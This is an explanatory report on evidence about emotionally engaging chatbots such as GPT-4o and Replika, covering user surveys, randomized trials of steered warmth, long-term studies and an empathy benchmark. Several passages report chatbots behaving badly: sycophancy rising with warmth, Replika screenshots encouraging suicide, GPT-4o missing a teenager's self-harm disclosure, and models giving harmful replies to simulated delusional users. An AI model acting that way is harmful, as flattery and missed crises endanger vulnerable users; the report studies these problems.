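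The scores for the period after 7 August add to this concern. Current users with conditions reported losing 4.1 points, their entire gain, even though OpenAI had restored the model for subscribers within days. The rerouting of sensitive conversations may have removed all of the benefit, or respondents' anger at OpenAI may have affected how they rated their lives. The survey cannot distinguish between the two.

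### The comparison with antidepressants

Duchesne and Xu describe GPT-4o's effect as comparable to or larger than that of antidepressants. They asked respondents with conditions to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they relied on the model as an accessibility aid. Differences in these ratings accounted for 8.4% of the variance in reported gains.

For antidepressants, Duchesne and Xu cite an average advantage over placebo of 0.30 to 0.36 standard deviations. A standard deviation is a measure of how far people typically are from the average. If half the patients in a trial get the drug, this advantage can be converted into a share of variance:

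share of variance = d² ÷ (d² + 4)

Here d is the advantage in standard deviations. The result is about 2% to 3%, which looks much smaller than 8.4%.

But the percentages measure different things. In a randomized trial, the 2% to 3% describes how much it mattered whether patients got the drug or the placebo. Everyone included in the survey calculation had used GPT-4o, and the 8.4% describes how closely their answers to one question matched their answers to another.

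Two hypothetical cases show why the share of variance explained by reliance doesn't measure how much the model helped. If GPT-4o improved everyone's life by an average of four points, regardless of how much they relied on it, reliance would explain none of the variance despite the large benefit. If the model helped nobody, but its most enthusiastic users rated both their reliance and their improvement highly, reliance could still explain 8.4% of the variance or far more.

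Duchesne and Xu also report a higher figure, 12.1%, but that calculation includes respondents' daily hours of use, age, gender and whether they lived in the United States. Daily hours are the survey's closest measure of dose, and they did not clearly predict how much people gained.

The 4.1-point gain itself can't be compared with antidepressant trial results either, because the survey had no placebo group whose improvement Duchesne and Xu could subtract.

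### How selection could produce a four-point gain

The way Duchesne and Xu recruited respondents could produce a large average gain even if the average user gained nothing. Imagine that the scores of all GPT-4o users changed by an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 2.4, the same spread as in the survey. Some people's lives improved and others' got worse, for all sorts of reasons. If the changes follow a bell curve and only the 11% with the largest gains answer the survey, then:

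smallest gain among respondents = 1.23 × 2.4 ≈ 2.9 points

average gain among respondents = 1.71 × 2.4 ≈ 4.1 points

The first multiplier is the point on a standard bell curve that only 11% of people exceed, and the second is the average for those people. The result matches the survey's 4.1 points even though the average user in this example gained nothing. GPT-4o had so many users that the 645 respondents could easily all have come from the most satisfied 11%.

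Selection this strict can't be the whole explanation, however. If everyone who answered had gained at least 2.9 points, the standard deviation of their answers would be only about 1.0. It was actually 2.4, so some respondents must have reported much smaller gains.

It is more realistic to assume that people became steadily more likely to answer the more they had gained. With a bell curve, the effect of this on the average is:

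points added by selection = ln(r) × 2.4²

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and r is how many times more likely a person is to answer with each extra point gained. This kind of selection leaves the spread at 2.4, as in the survey. The table shows how much of the 4.1 points this selection would explain.

| Increase in the chance of answering per extra point gained | Points added by selection | Average change among all users |
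|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0.1 |

In the last row, a person who had gained six points would be 64 times as likely to answer as someone whose life had not changed. That difference is large but plausible, because people who got nothing from GPT-4o rarely follow a campaign to save it. We can't tell which row is closest to the truth, because nobody knows how many people saw the survey and ignored it.

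The last column could include errors of memory and recovery from a low point as well as real benefit. The survey cannot show how much each contributed, so this column doesn't measure the model's effect either.

A respondent's improvement can be real even if the sample is self-selected. GPT-4o could have greatly improved several hundred people's lives while leaving the average user no better off, and those people would be the most likely to respond.

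#### Users who found no replacement

The same problem affects the claim that GPT-4o was irreplaceable. Duchesne and Xu report that 90% of current users with conditions had looked for an alternative to meet their accessibility needs, and that 95% of those who looked found none adequate. But they asked only people who were still using GPT-4o, and anyone who had found a good substitute had probably already left. Among 47 former users who had relied on the model mainly for accessibility, about a third cited a suitable alternative as a reason for leaving.

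In February 2026 Duchesne and Xu sent a second survey to respondents with conditions who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. About half, 110 people, answered. All 80 who had tried GPT-5.2 as a replacement said it did not meet their needs. OpenAI had announced GPT-4o's retirement four days before the survey went out, and respondents knew any praise for its successor could weaken their case. They may all have been sincere, but unanimity would be surprising in a more varied group of users.

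### An earlier claim that a chatbot prevented suicides

People credited chatbots with saving lives before the campaign for GPT-4o began. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika, an AI companion app, for more than a month. In answers to open questions, 30 of them (3%) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One student said that on at least one occasion it had been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life."

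This survey, from late 2021, reached a broader group than the GPT-4o survey did. Maples and colleagues report that they recruited participants at random by email from a list of app users and paid each one $20, which gave indifferent users a reason to reply. About 37% of participants reported no positive outcome. But students who had stopped using Replika within a month, or who had died, could not take part.

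The researchers did not establish how many of the students had been suicidal, so the 3% is not a success rate. The share of suicidal students who credited Replika with saving them would be half if 60 had been suicidal, but one in ten if 300 had been. Nobody asked about suicide, so other students may have been helped this way without mentioning it, and any whom the app had made more suicidal had no prompt to report that either.

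Maples and colleagues warned that, because of selection bias, more research was needed before drawing conclusions about the app's effectiveness. But 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* reported that Replika's founder had been citing the suicide result on podcasts to promote the app. One podcast host spoke of reducing suicides by "something like 25% or more", according to The Luddite's *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026). Nothing in the study supports that estimate.

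#### The dispute over the study

In November 2025 the journal that published the study printed a critique by Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz. SOCKS's *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research* explains that they argued Maples and colleagues had left out important context about how the company marketed Replika and how people used it. The Luddite, a blog whose author helped write the critique, says many users came to the app for romance or sex. It also argues that Maples should have disclosed that she headed a company that sells AI tutoring.

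Maples and colleagues replied that later advertising could not show who had used Replika in 2021. They said they had contacted its maker only to get information they needed for ethics approval. They also said that Maples had founded her company in 2023 and that it had no financial connection to the research.

404 Media added that Replika itself had sent one user the invitation to the study. It also found users who had posted screenshots of the app encouraging suicide. The same app could help one person and endanger another, so these screenshots do not disprove the 30 accounts. For the same reason, a survey that happened to collect stories of rescue could not establish the app's overall effect on suicide.

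The critics are right that people who chose a companion app may differ from other students, and from people who use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. They also cite a study in which almost nobody had started using Replika for emotional support. This is a weaker objection, because people can find a product helpful in ways they did not expect. The main weakness of the study they criticize is that it did not compare users with similar students who did not use the app. That weakness would remain even if the critics were wrong about the marketing and the conflict of interest.

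Later publications interpret the result differently. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a research review, combines it with other studies to suggest that chatbots may help indirectly by relieving loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) presents it as a reason for careful study instead of dismissal, which is about as much as the 30 accounts can support.

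### What the testimony does establish

Testimony can show how people use a product even without a comparison group. In the GPT-4o survey, 87% of 78 autistic respondents valued being able to communicate with the model naturally, without "translating" for it. About 72% said it understood their literal or detailed way of communicating, and 54% said its predictable patterns reduced their mental load. Testing a model's knowledge or coding ability would not reveal that some users depend on its manner staying the same.

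These percentages still apply only to the people who answered, and the wording of some questions inflated the results. For example, 90% of the autistic respondents called GPT-4o a "cognitive bridge", meaning that its stable patterns helped them process information and deal with other people. But the only positive answers offered were that it helped significantly or was essential, and Duchesne and Xu acknowledge that people who found it moderately useful may have chosen one of these.

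The survey also identified features that matter to small groups. Among 62 respondents who used GPT-4o's voice, 34 said that speaking was essential to how they processed information, and six had motor or visual limitations that made text difficult. Six people are too few to estimate how common such needs are, but their answers show that removing a voice feature could leave some people without a practical way to use the product. Developers should check for this before retiring a voice feature.

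Counts from the survey can serve as minimums. At least 236 respondents with conditions described GPT-4o as a significant or essential accessibility aid, so a company deciding whether to offer extra notice or help with switching can expect that some users would need it. The count doesn't establish whether the model does more good than harm, because that depends on what happened to everyone else.

The written answers may be the most informative part of the survey. They include 247 examples of how GPT-4o had helped and 89 accounts of the effects of leaving it. Duchesne and Xu presented these as word clouds, which show how often words appear but not what happened to each person. Two independent readers could instead record what each person used the model for, what they had tried before and what they did when it was unavailable.

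Testimonials can suggest hypotheses to test in trials. If autistic users report that a chatbot's predictable manner helps them, researchers could randomly assign autistic volunteers to a chatbot that always responds in the same style or to one whose style changes between sessions. They could then compare how tired the volunteers felt and how well they completed a practical task, such as preparing for an appointment.

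To test whether GPT-4o was irreplaceable, OpenAI could give willing users either GPT-4o or a newer model for several weeks without saying which. Some would recognize GPT-4o's style, so researchers should ask all participants to guess which model they had. If the newer model helped people just as much when they couldn't tell the difference, the problem would be more with the switch than with the newer model. Separate tests can measure whether newer models became less empathetic.

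### Cheap ways to improve the evidence

A campaign could get much better evidence without paying for a trial. It could start by finding people who tried the model and stopped because it did little for them. Duchesne and Xu included former users, but 97% of those who had left ChatGPT said rerouting was one of their reasons. Most had left because they could no longer rely on getting GPT-4o, so they were hardly disappointed with the model itself.

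Campaigners could advertise the next survey through disability organizations and general technology forums, and call it a survey about chatbots without naming GPT-4o. They should record how many people open it and how many finish. OpenAI could do better by inviting a random sample of everyone who used the model in a given month, including people who have since stopped, and sending reminders to those who do not reply.

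Questions about improvement should also make it just as easy to report that nothing changed or that things got worse. To learn about suicide, researchers would have to ask every participant whether they had been suicidal and then whether the chatbot had helped, harmed or made no difference. They would also need a plan for responding to anyone in danger. For depression, they could use an established questionnaire instead of a single ten-point scale, so that they could compare the answers with those from other studies.

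Surveys would rely much less on memory if they began before a change. Once GPT-4o's retirement was announced, campaigners could have asked users to rate their current wellbeing before the model was retired, then asked again one and three months afterward. Duchesne and Xu already had email addresses for some of their respondents. Asking users of other models the same questions would help separate the effects of the retirement from those of the season or the news.

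Respondents who want GPT-4o back might still exaggerate their distress after losing it. Researchers could check their answers against measures that are harder to exaggerate, such as days missed from work or, with permission, medical records. A fall in wellbeing would show only that losing the model hurt people, which could happen even if they had been no better off with it than before they started using it.

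## What do controlled and long-term studies find about emotionally engaging chatbots?

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots or followed chatbot users for up to a year. In the main trials, warmer chatbots made people more attached and made them feel better for a while, but over three or four weeks they did little on average to improve loneliness or mental health. But most trial participants had not sought out a companion, and they talked to the chatbot for only a few minutes a day.

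### Making one model warmer or colder

The largest experiment is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They studied what they call relationship-seeking, which includes joking, expressing simulated emotion, claiming lived experience and showing a personal interest in the user. This largely matches emotional engagement.

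If they had compared two commercial chatbots, any difference might have come from the better model's knowledge or writing. They instead took a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and adjusted its warmth through a technique called steering. As a language model processes text, it turns the words into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one distant. They then trained a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, that made warm replies more likely when they added it in one of the middle layers and distant replies more likely when they subtracted it:

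steered numbers = model's own numbers + (dose × steering vector)

The trials used five doses. The model was colder at −1 and −0.5, behaved as usual at 0, and was warmer at +0.5 and +1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of the model's warmth rose steadily with the dose, while the coherence of its replies stayed about the same.

The researchers steered the models rather than simply instructing them to be friendly, because users can override instructions during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through, the warmth of instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the warmth of strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, this test used steering doses of −1.5 and +1.5, which were stronger than those in the trials. Some trial participants may therefore have changed their model's manner,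 which would make the effects of warmth look smaller than they were.

Steering also changed the model's sycophancy along with its warmth. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, so the trials show the combined effects of the two traits. GPT-4o's critics complained of the same combination, but a developer can't tell from these trials whether a warm model that disagreed with its users would have the same effects.

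### Four weeks of conversation

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the census by age, gender and race. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 stayed to the end. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal matters or government policy), and a model that either could or could not draw on earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

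Participants rated the model from 0 to 100 after each conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that, over the month, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful.

The warm versions' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 points by the twentieth, as people gradually tired of them and came to like the cold versions more. A company that trains its models on users' reactions to single answers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm model after a month.

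### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the urge to have more. The two usually go together, but smokers can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with chatbots. They measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, and wanting by separation distress. At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over.

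Separation distress averaged 6 points higher among participants who used the warm versions. It rose in every group, by about 2 points a week, and rose faster for those with warm versions. Participants felt less understood by the AI over time, although those with warm versions felt more understood on average. Those who had used a warm version also scored about 6 points higher on how inclined they were to seek AI companionship in the future.

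Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so part of it may have been a reaction to the study ending.

The researchers also used a measure that did not depend on ratings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or say goodbye to the AI, which took time and earned no extra pay. About 44% said goodbye. The odds were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Averaged over the doses, people with warm versions were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than those with cold ones, so this test is better evidence for an effect of repeated conversation than for an effect of warmth.

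To see whether liking and wanting diverged within individuals, the researchers sorted participants by the direction in which each had moved over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

They interpret falling liking with rising wanting as a sign that dependency may be forming. To express how much warmth added to this risk, they borrowed a measure from epidemiology:

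number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with warm versions − share affected with cold versions)

One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Together with the reported odds ratio, this implies that about 25% of the warm group and 21% of the cold group showed it. The number fell from 23 to 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm version to people who discussed policy with a cold one. Discussing personal matters with a warm version is closer to how people use AI companions.

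"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern because the classification depends only on the direction of change. It includes people whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly, even if they lost no sleep, money or friends.

### The dose that attached people most

Participants found the model most engaging and became most attached to it at +0.5. At +1 they liked it less and felt less attached. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They suggest that intense emotional displays from a machine put people off.

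The researchers also had an AI model score the warmth of 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model matched a dose of about +0.28. Commercial models appear to be approaching the peak, although it could lie some way above or below +0.5, since the trials tested only five doses.

Given this curve, a developer who tones down an extremely warm model could make it less off-putting and so increase users' attachment to it.

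### Little change in wellbeing

Before and after the month, participants filled in established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into scores for emotional health and social health. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

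Given these ranges, any average benefit of warmth to emotional health in this trial was probably no more than a sixth of the average advantage of antidepressants over placebo, which the #keep4o survey used for comparison. That advantage is at least 0.30 standard deviations. People felt better immediately after talking to a warm version, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but that effect also faded over the month.

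People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only a single session, while the policy group's was better. This suggests that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time participants could have spent on something more useful. The comparison with the single-session group is less reliable, again because participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials.

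The randomized comparison shows what warmth adds to a chatbot, but not whether people are better off with a cold chatbot than with none. It is strong evidence that a warm manner alone does not improve most people's mental health within a month, but much weaker evidence about people who turn to a chatbot during a suicidal crisis.

### A trial of GPT-4o itself

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of GPT-4o by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They assigned each of 981 people to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants were to talk to the model for at least five minutes a day.

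Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported some effects of both, which people may still cite, but the revised analysis does not support them. With about 327 people using each mode, a simple comparison would reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, so smaller effects remain possible.

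People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse on all four measures. Heavy use may have harmed them, but people who were already lonely may also have talked to it for longer. The associations were small. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites standardized coefficients of about 0.03 to 0.06 from the trial.

Across all nine groups, loneliness fell slightly during the month, and so did time with other people. Every group used GPT-4o, so the researchers could not tell whether the model had caused either change. Neither supporters nor critics of the model can therefore cite these changes as evidence of its effects.

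### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano did include a group without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The analysis covers the 155 who finished.

The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. But they had only 78 and 77 people, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would probably have missed a benefit as large as that of antidepressants, so its null result is much weaker evidence than the one from Kirk and colleagues.

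The one difference was that, after one week and again after two, Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to, scoring about 1.95 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the players. The difference had disappeared by the end. It is hard to say whether it was a good sign, because the questions covered what people "want or need", so a higher score could reflect a new interest in other people, a need that the chatbot had failed to meet, or both.

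The Replika users who attributed more human qualities to the chatbot were also more likely to say it had helped their relationships. By the last day the correlation was 0.71, which is very strong for this kind of research. But they did not score higher on the separate 18-question measure of social health. Either the questionnaire missed a real improvement, or seeing the chatbot as a person led people to credit it with changes that had not happened.

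Replika did not prove especially habit-forming either. Four weeks after the study, 14 of the 65 people from the Replika group who responded had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. But the Replika group had started using it because researchers paid them to, so the result is weak evidence about how hard it is to stop for someone who sought out a companion.

In another trial that Guingrich and Graziano describe, Chandra and colleagues followed 149 people for five weeks. They encouraged 89 of them to discuss social and emotional matters with an ordinary chatbot for ten minutes a day, while the rest used AI and the internet as usual. The first group grew more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them. Greater attachment, like the separation distress that Kirk and colleagues measured, does not necessarily amount to emotional reliance.

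### Relief from loneliness

The most favorable results come from studies of how people feel soon after a conversation. In the research review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas describes experiments in which he and his colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness. It helped more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

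In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation, but the relief did not build up from one day to the next. This fits the brief lift in mood that Kirk and colleagues observed. It also suggests how a sincere user could report feeling less lonely after every conversation while a questionnaire at the end of the month showed no change.

A chatbot may still be a poor substitute for a person. The same review describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people texted daily with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen peer. Texting with the peer reduced loneliness more. But the human pairs had first met briefly in person, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison was uneven.

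Chatbots do better when researchers compare them with no intervention. In a six-week trial that Cachia, De Freitas and colleagues published in 2026, college students who received a wellness chatbot reported better wellbeing, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university than students who did not. The chatbot was built to support wellbeing, unlike a general model that happens to be affectionate.

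In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms improved more among those who used it for four weeks than among those on a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting no help, so some of the difference may have come from expectation and attention. The result shows that a chatbot can help people with mental illness when clinicians design it and supervise its use, but OpenAI did not have clinicians do either for the users who treated GPT-4o as a therapist.

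### A year on Character.AI

A trial of a few weeks cannot show what happens to people who keep a chatbot companion for years. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. About half had already used it for more than a year. The study surveyed 439 of them again, an average of 12 months later.

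People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the end, and they also used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Those who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with other people had lower wellbeing. The researchers multiplied these two associations to estimate how much of the link with wellbeing ran through in-person contact. For intensity of use, the calculation is roughly:

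indirect association = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose use was one standard deviation above average would thus have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, a difference too small to notice in a single user. After the researchers accounted for initial wellbeing and chatbot use at the end, initial use had no clear direct association with later wellbeing.

The study's subtitle says that AI companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing "through" lower human interaction, which suggests a causal chain. But the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, together with later chatbot use and wellbeing. Suppose a woman moves to a new city between the surveys, sees her friends less, feels worse and talks to Character.AI more. Her answers would fit the pattern even if the chatbot had no effect on her or made the move easier to bear. To show that chatbots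 displace friends, researchers would at least have to measure contact at the start and find that it fell after chatbot use rose.

Dropout is another problem. Only 37% of participants returned for the second survey, mostly because nearly 60% of the original group had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive use than those who did not. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction for this, but it relies on assumptions about people who never took the second survey.

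In another 12-month study, Folk and Dunn (2026) examined whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues cite it among studies that associate AI companions with problems such as loneliness and reliance. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the study had no control group without AI. Repeated surveys can help show which change came first, but another event, such as a divorce, could still cause both the loneliness and the AI use.

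#### Why heavy users look worse than trial participants

People who choose to use chatbots heavily report worse lives, but people assigned to a warm or engaging chatbot in studies do not become measurably worse off. The simplest explanation is that people with worse lives use chatbots more, in which case limiting their use would do little good.

The trials do not rule out the other explanation, because they tested only light use. Kirk and colleagues had people talk for five to ten minutes on weekdays, or about three hours at most over the month. Some people in the lawsuits and clinical reports talked to a chatbot for longer than that in a single night. If harm starts only after several hours a day, a trial of short conversations would miss it. The harm would appear among the heavy users in the observational studies, but it would be hard to separate from the effects of other differences between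 them and lighter users.

### People already attached to a chatbot

The trials also provide little evidence about the people who testify. In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, 4% of participants already used AI daily for companionship or emotional support, or about 80 people spread over all the conditions. The trial measured what happens when an average adult starts using a new chatbot, while #keep4o supporters describe an established relationship with one model.

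In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, 110 of whom then talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants began to see the new chatbot much as they saw their own companion. The study did not test whether either chatbot helped or harmed them, but it shows that researchers can recruit attached users for experiments.

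Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analyzed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially, three-quarters of them with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. They found five types of user, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more the AI satisfied the person's need to feel cared for and connected, but loneliness differed little between the types. A user could therefore be right that a chatbot makes them feel cared for and still be about as lonely as other users. Participants were surveyed only once, so the study cannot show whether users with the closest bonds would have been lonelier without the AI.

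### Disabled users

Many of the strongest claims for GPT-4o come from disabled people, and no trial described here tests those claims. Kirk and colleagues recorded whether participants were disabled. They used this information to adjust their overall results and to examine who already turned to AI for companionship, but they do not report the chatbot's effects on disabled people separately. A representative sample also contains few people with any particular condition. If about 1% of adults are autistic, a sample of 2,028 would include around 20 of them, or about four at each dose.

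The outcome measures would be a poor fit even in a larger sample. An autistic user may value a chatbot because it helps them prepare for a phone call, and a loneliness questionnaire would not measure that benefit.

Guingrich and Graziano grouped the Replika users by vulnerability, based on their mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. The 31 more vulnerable users did not report greater social effects than the other 47, but with so few people, the study could have detected only a large difference.

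### When gains and losses cancel out

In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI. They conclude that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state a person brings to it, so some people do better and others worse. Interviews with 30 volunteers cannot show how common each outcome is, but if the conclusion is right, a trial would find an average effect near zero.

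Researchers can check for this without knowing in advance who gains and who loses. If a warm chatbot helps some people and harms others, their scores at the end should be more spread out than those of people with a cold one. Suppose that warmth raised the wellbeing of half its users by 0.5 standard deviations and lowered that of the other half by the same amount, regardless of how they would otherwise have scored. The average would not move, but the spread would grow:

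new standard deviation = √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12

Kirk and colleagues' main trial had about 800 people in the warm groups and 800 in the cold ones, enough to easily detect a 12% increase in spread. If only a tenth of users had the same gain and another tenth had the same loss, the spread would grow by just 2.5%, which a trial of that size would probably miss. The check can therefore reveal large opposite effects in many people, but not in a small minority.

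### How large a trial would have to be

The most serious gap in this evidence is that the trials could miss rare, severe harm. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trials had a button for reporting harm during conversations, but used it only for technical problems. This is reassuring about common harms, though someone who was becoming delusional might not press it. If a chatbot severely harmed one user in 1,000 within a month, there would still have been a 45% chance that none of the about 800 people with warm versions was severely harmed.

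To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, researchers would need about 3,000 people using the chatbot. To show that the chatbot was responsible, they would also need a comparison group and enough cases to rule out chance. A standard formula gives the size of each group:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

p₁ is the share of people who suffer the harm with the warm chatbot, and p₀ is the same share in the comparison group. 7.85 comes from two common conventions, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. In each row of the table, the chatbot harms one additional person in 1,000.

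| Cases per 1,000 in the comparison group | Cases per 1,000 with the warm chatbot | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 1 | 2 | 23,500 | 47,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 163,000 | 326,000 |

The more common a problem is without the chatbot, the harder it is to detect the extra cases. New psychotic disorders are so rare in any one month that the first row applies to them. Suicidal thoughts are far more common, so a trial would need a sample size closer to the one in the last row. Kirk and colleagues' main trial included 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, about an eighth of the number needed even in the easiest case. For a harm that affected one person in 10,000, the easiest case would require about 157,000 people.

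Any university would struggle to recruit 326,000 people, but that is fewer than one in 2,000 of ChatGPT's users. A company with as many users as OpenAI could ask for volunteers, randomly assign them to warmer or less warm versions of its chatbot, and compare the groups. It would still need a reliable way to find out who had been harmed, including people who had stopped using the product, and a rule for ending the trial early if one group began to do worse.

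## When users and measurements disagree, which should give way?

Many supporters of GPT-4o say that newer models lack its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested that claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* and found no clear difference in empathy between GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models. The users may have been mistaken, or the test may not have measured what they meant by empathy.

### A test of the lost empathy

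A clinical psychologist wrote ten user messages for each of 14 conversations. Eight were about mental health problems, such as panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and six were about companionship, including one in which a lonely retiree comes to depend on the chatbot. Keeman and Keeman ran every conversation five times each with GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, and o4-mini, a reasoning model they had included by mistake. An AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including these three.

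| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Chance could easily explain the differences in empathy, but not those in crisis detection and advice safety. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognizing danger but more likely to give advice best left to a professional. When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for advice safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

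Keeman and Keeman had expected GPT-4o to score higher on empathy, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result. The sample was also large enough to be informative. A rough calculation from their figures puts GPT-5-mini's advantage in empathy between −0.13 and 0.33 points, so GPT-4o was probably no more than 0.13 points ahead on this scale.

### What the empathy scores could have missed

The scale itself is a bigger problem. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which suggests that GPT-5-mini rarely gave a cold reply to someone in distress. But with scores this close to the maximum, the scale could not distinguish a good reply from one that a user would remember for years.

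Keeman and Keeman also instructed every model to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations." They describe the results as the models' default behavior, but users who complain that a model has become cold are describing how it behaves when nobody has asked it to be warm.

The test also used somewhat different models from the ones campaigners compared. Its version of GPT-4o was from August 2024, and OpenAI later updated the model in ChatGPT. The test also used GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, whereas the main alternative when subscribers lost GPT-4o in February 2026 was GPT-5.2.

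Keeman and Keeman accessed the models through OpenAI's API, and the same model can behave differently there than in ChatGPT. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations in which another AI played a user with conspiracy theories, delusions or unusual ideas. Human graders found that GPT-4o recommended outside help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. GPT-5's behavior through the API also shifted from mostly harmful to mostly protective between August and October 2025.

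No human clinician checked the AI judge's scores. The judge runs on EmpathyC, a platform owned by the first author's company, and nobody had independently validated its scoring rules. Keeman and Keeman cite research showing that apologetic wording can strongly affect AI judges' safety ratings. If their judge similarly raised scores for stock phrases of sympathy, almost any modern chatbot would score high.

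The scoring rules define empathy as emotional attunement, validation and reflecting the user's feelings back. A user who says GPT-4o had more empathy may instead mean that it joked, followed tangents or didn't use bullet points when responding to grief. If so, the scores don't contradict the user.

Keeman and Keeman's data give little support to their suggestion that GPT-4o was more variable and that users remembered its best moments. GPT-4o's empathy scores had a standard deviation of 0.73, only slightly above GPT-5-mini's 0.63. Scores for o4-mini varied more than either model's, but users never mounted a comparable campaign for it. Keeman and Keeman reply that few consumers talked to o4-mini, which may be true but leaves their theory untested.

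### Do people without an attachment notice a difference?

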